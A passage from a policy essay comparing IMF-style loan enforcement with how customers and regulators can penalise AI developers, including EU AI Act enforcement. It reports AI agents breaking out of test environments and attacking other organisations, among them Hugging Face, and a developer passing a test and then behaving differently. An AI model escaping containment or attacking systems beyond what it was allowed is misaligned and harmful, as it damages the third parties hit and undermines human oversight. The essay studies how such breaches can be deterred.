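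The last argument has some weight, because an enforcer often depends on the other side for information. The IMF had this problem with Russia, whose central bank misreported its reserves in 1996. But the argument is a better reason to excuse the breach than the delay. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the incident before it told anyone in Australia, and then it wrote to a general inbox. A government could be lenient with companies that report promptly and still punish late reports, which is roughly what a reporting deadline would allow.

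OpenAI's response resembles the corrective action that the IMF accepts as grounds for a waiver. OpenAI will also pay for some government security work with credits from a $1 billion fund, whose spending so far has been mostly in the United States. This may well make Australian systems safer, but it also gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with the company. An IMF borrower's corrective action doesn't usually provide the IMF with a free service.

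### How AI contracts differ from loans

A frontier developer usually depends less on any one customer than a borrower in crisis depends on the IMF. The developer may have thousands of business customers and many investors, while a government that has lost investors' trust may have no other lender. A customer's threat to leave is therefore less effective, even when the customer is willing to carry it out.

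Competition between developers has the opposite effect, because it makes it easier for a customer to punish one of them. The Defense Department could cut off Anthropic partly because it had agreements with three other developers. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued on similar grounds against any government bailout of AI companies, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace one that failed. The IMF, by contrast, could not have brought stability to Russia by lending to a different country.

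The invented example from the section on Africa can show how these two differences combine. The lender there gained 10 units by holding out against an important borrower but lost 4 a month, so it could credibly threaten a suspension of at most 2.5 months. Suppose a customer faces the same figures but can move to an equally good model in two months. It loses 8 units during the move and nothing after that, which is less than the 10 it gains by holding out, so it can credibly threaten to leave for good.

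The borrower in the example gained 5 units by breaking a condition and lost 1 for each month without money. A developer with many other customers might lose only 0.2 units a month when one leaves. If that customer's contract has two years left, the developer loses 4.8 units in total, less than the 5 it gains by breaking its promise. The threat is now credible but doesn't deter the developer. If other customers also leave when they hear about the breach, raising its loss to 1 unit a month, it loses 24 units over the two years and would do better to comply. Publicity may therefore matter more than the size of any single contract.

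Replacing a developer is often harder than this. A department may have spent months building a model into its systems and getting it approved for sensitive work. One developer may also be ahead in a skill that an intelligence agency badly wants, such as finding security flaws. The reports about the National Security Agency suggest that Anthropic's rivals were not a full substitute. Competition also makes it easier for a government to replace a developer, whether for ignoring safety limits or for insisting on them.

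Ending a contract is blunter than withholding a loan tranche, because the customer loses the whole service at once. A customer may therefore prefer to overlook a moderate breach. The designation of Anthropic was blunter still, because it also affected the department's contractors.

Customers could write contracts with smaller penalties. They could make part of the fee depend on passing a security test, suspend a model from one kind of work, or use it less if they pay by usage. As with the EU's partial payments to Ukraine, a smaller penalty helps only if it reduces the customer's loss by more than it reduces the developer's.

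The last difference is that some harms are permanent. A government that fails to pass a tax law can pass it a year later and receive the delayed loan payment. OpenAI can fix the weakness that let its agent escape, but it can't undo the intrusion, and a more serious attack might leave damage that no later improvement would repair. After such a harm, punishing the developer helps only by deterring future breaches, but it hurts the customer immediately. This makes it tempting to accept an apology instead. A large enough harm might cause so much public anger that leniency becomes impossible, but the penalty would still come too late for the victims.

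Permanent harm is therefore a reason to demand more of the developer before deployment, when the customer does not yet rely on the model. Independent testing before deployment would work like the prior actions on the World Bank's policy loans. It would also have the same drawback, since a developer can pass a test once and behave differently later.

These differences probably make leniency a smaller problem for an ordinary business customer than for the IMF, and weak penalties a larger one. The lending evidence seems most relevant where a security agency depends on a model that no rival can match, and where the officials who would have to approve a penalty also want the developer to succeed.

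### Regulators

Regulators enforce laws, so they can act against a developer even if they buy nothing from it. They can also fine a developer without giving up the use of its model, so they lose much less by imposing a penalty than a customer does by ending a contract. But they answer to superiors who may value the developer or want to avoid a quarrel with its home government. American officials, for example, have often attacked European rules on American technology companies.

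The European Commission may soon show how this works in practice. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected anyone based in the EU.

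On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, therefore, the Commission had neither opened a formal investigation nor accused either company of breaking the law.

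The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August. But the Act exempts research, and both sets of attacks happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. If the Commission drops the matter, the exemption could be the reason, so the decision alone would not show reluctance to punish valuable companies.
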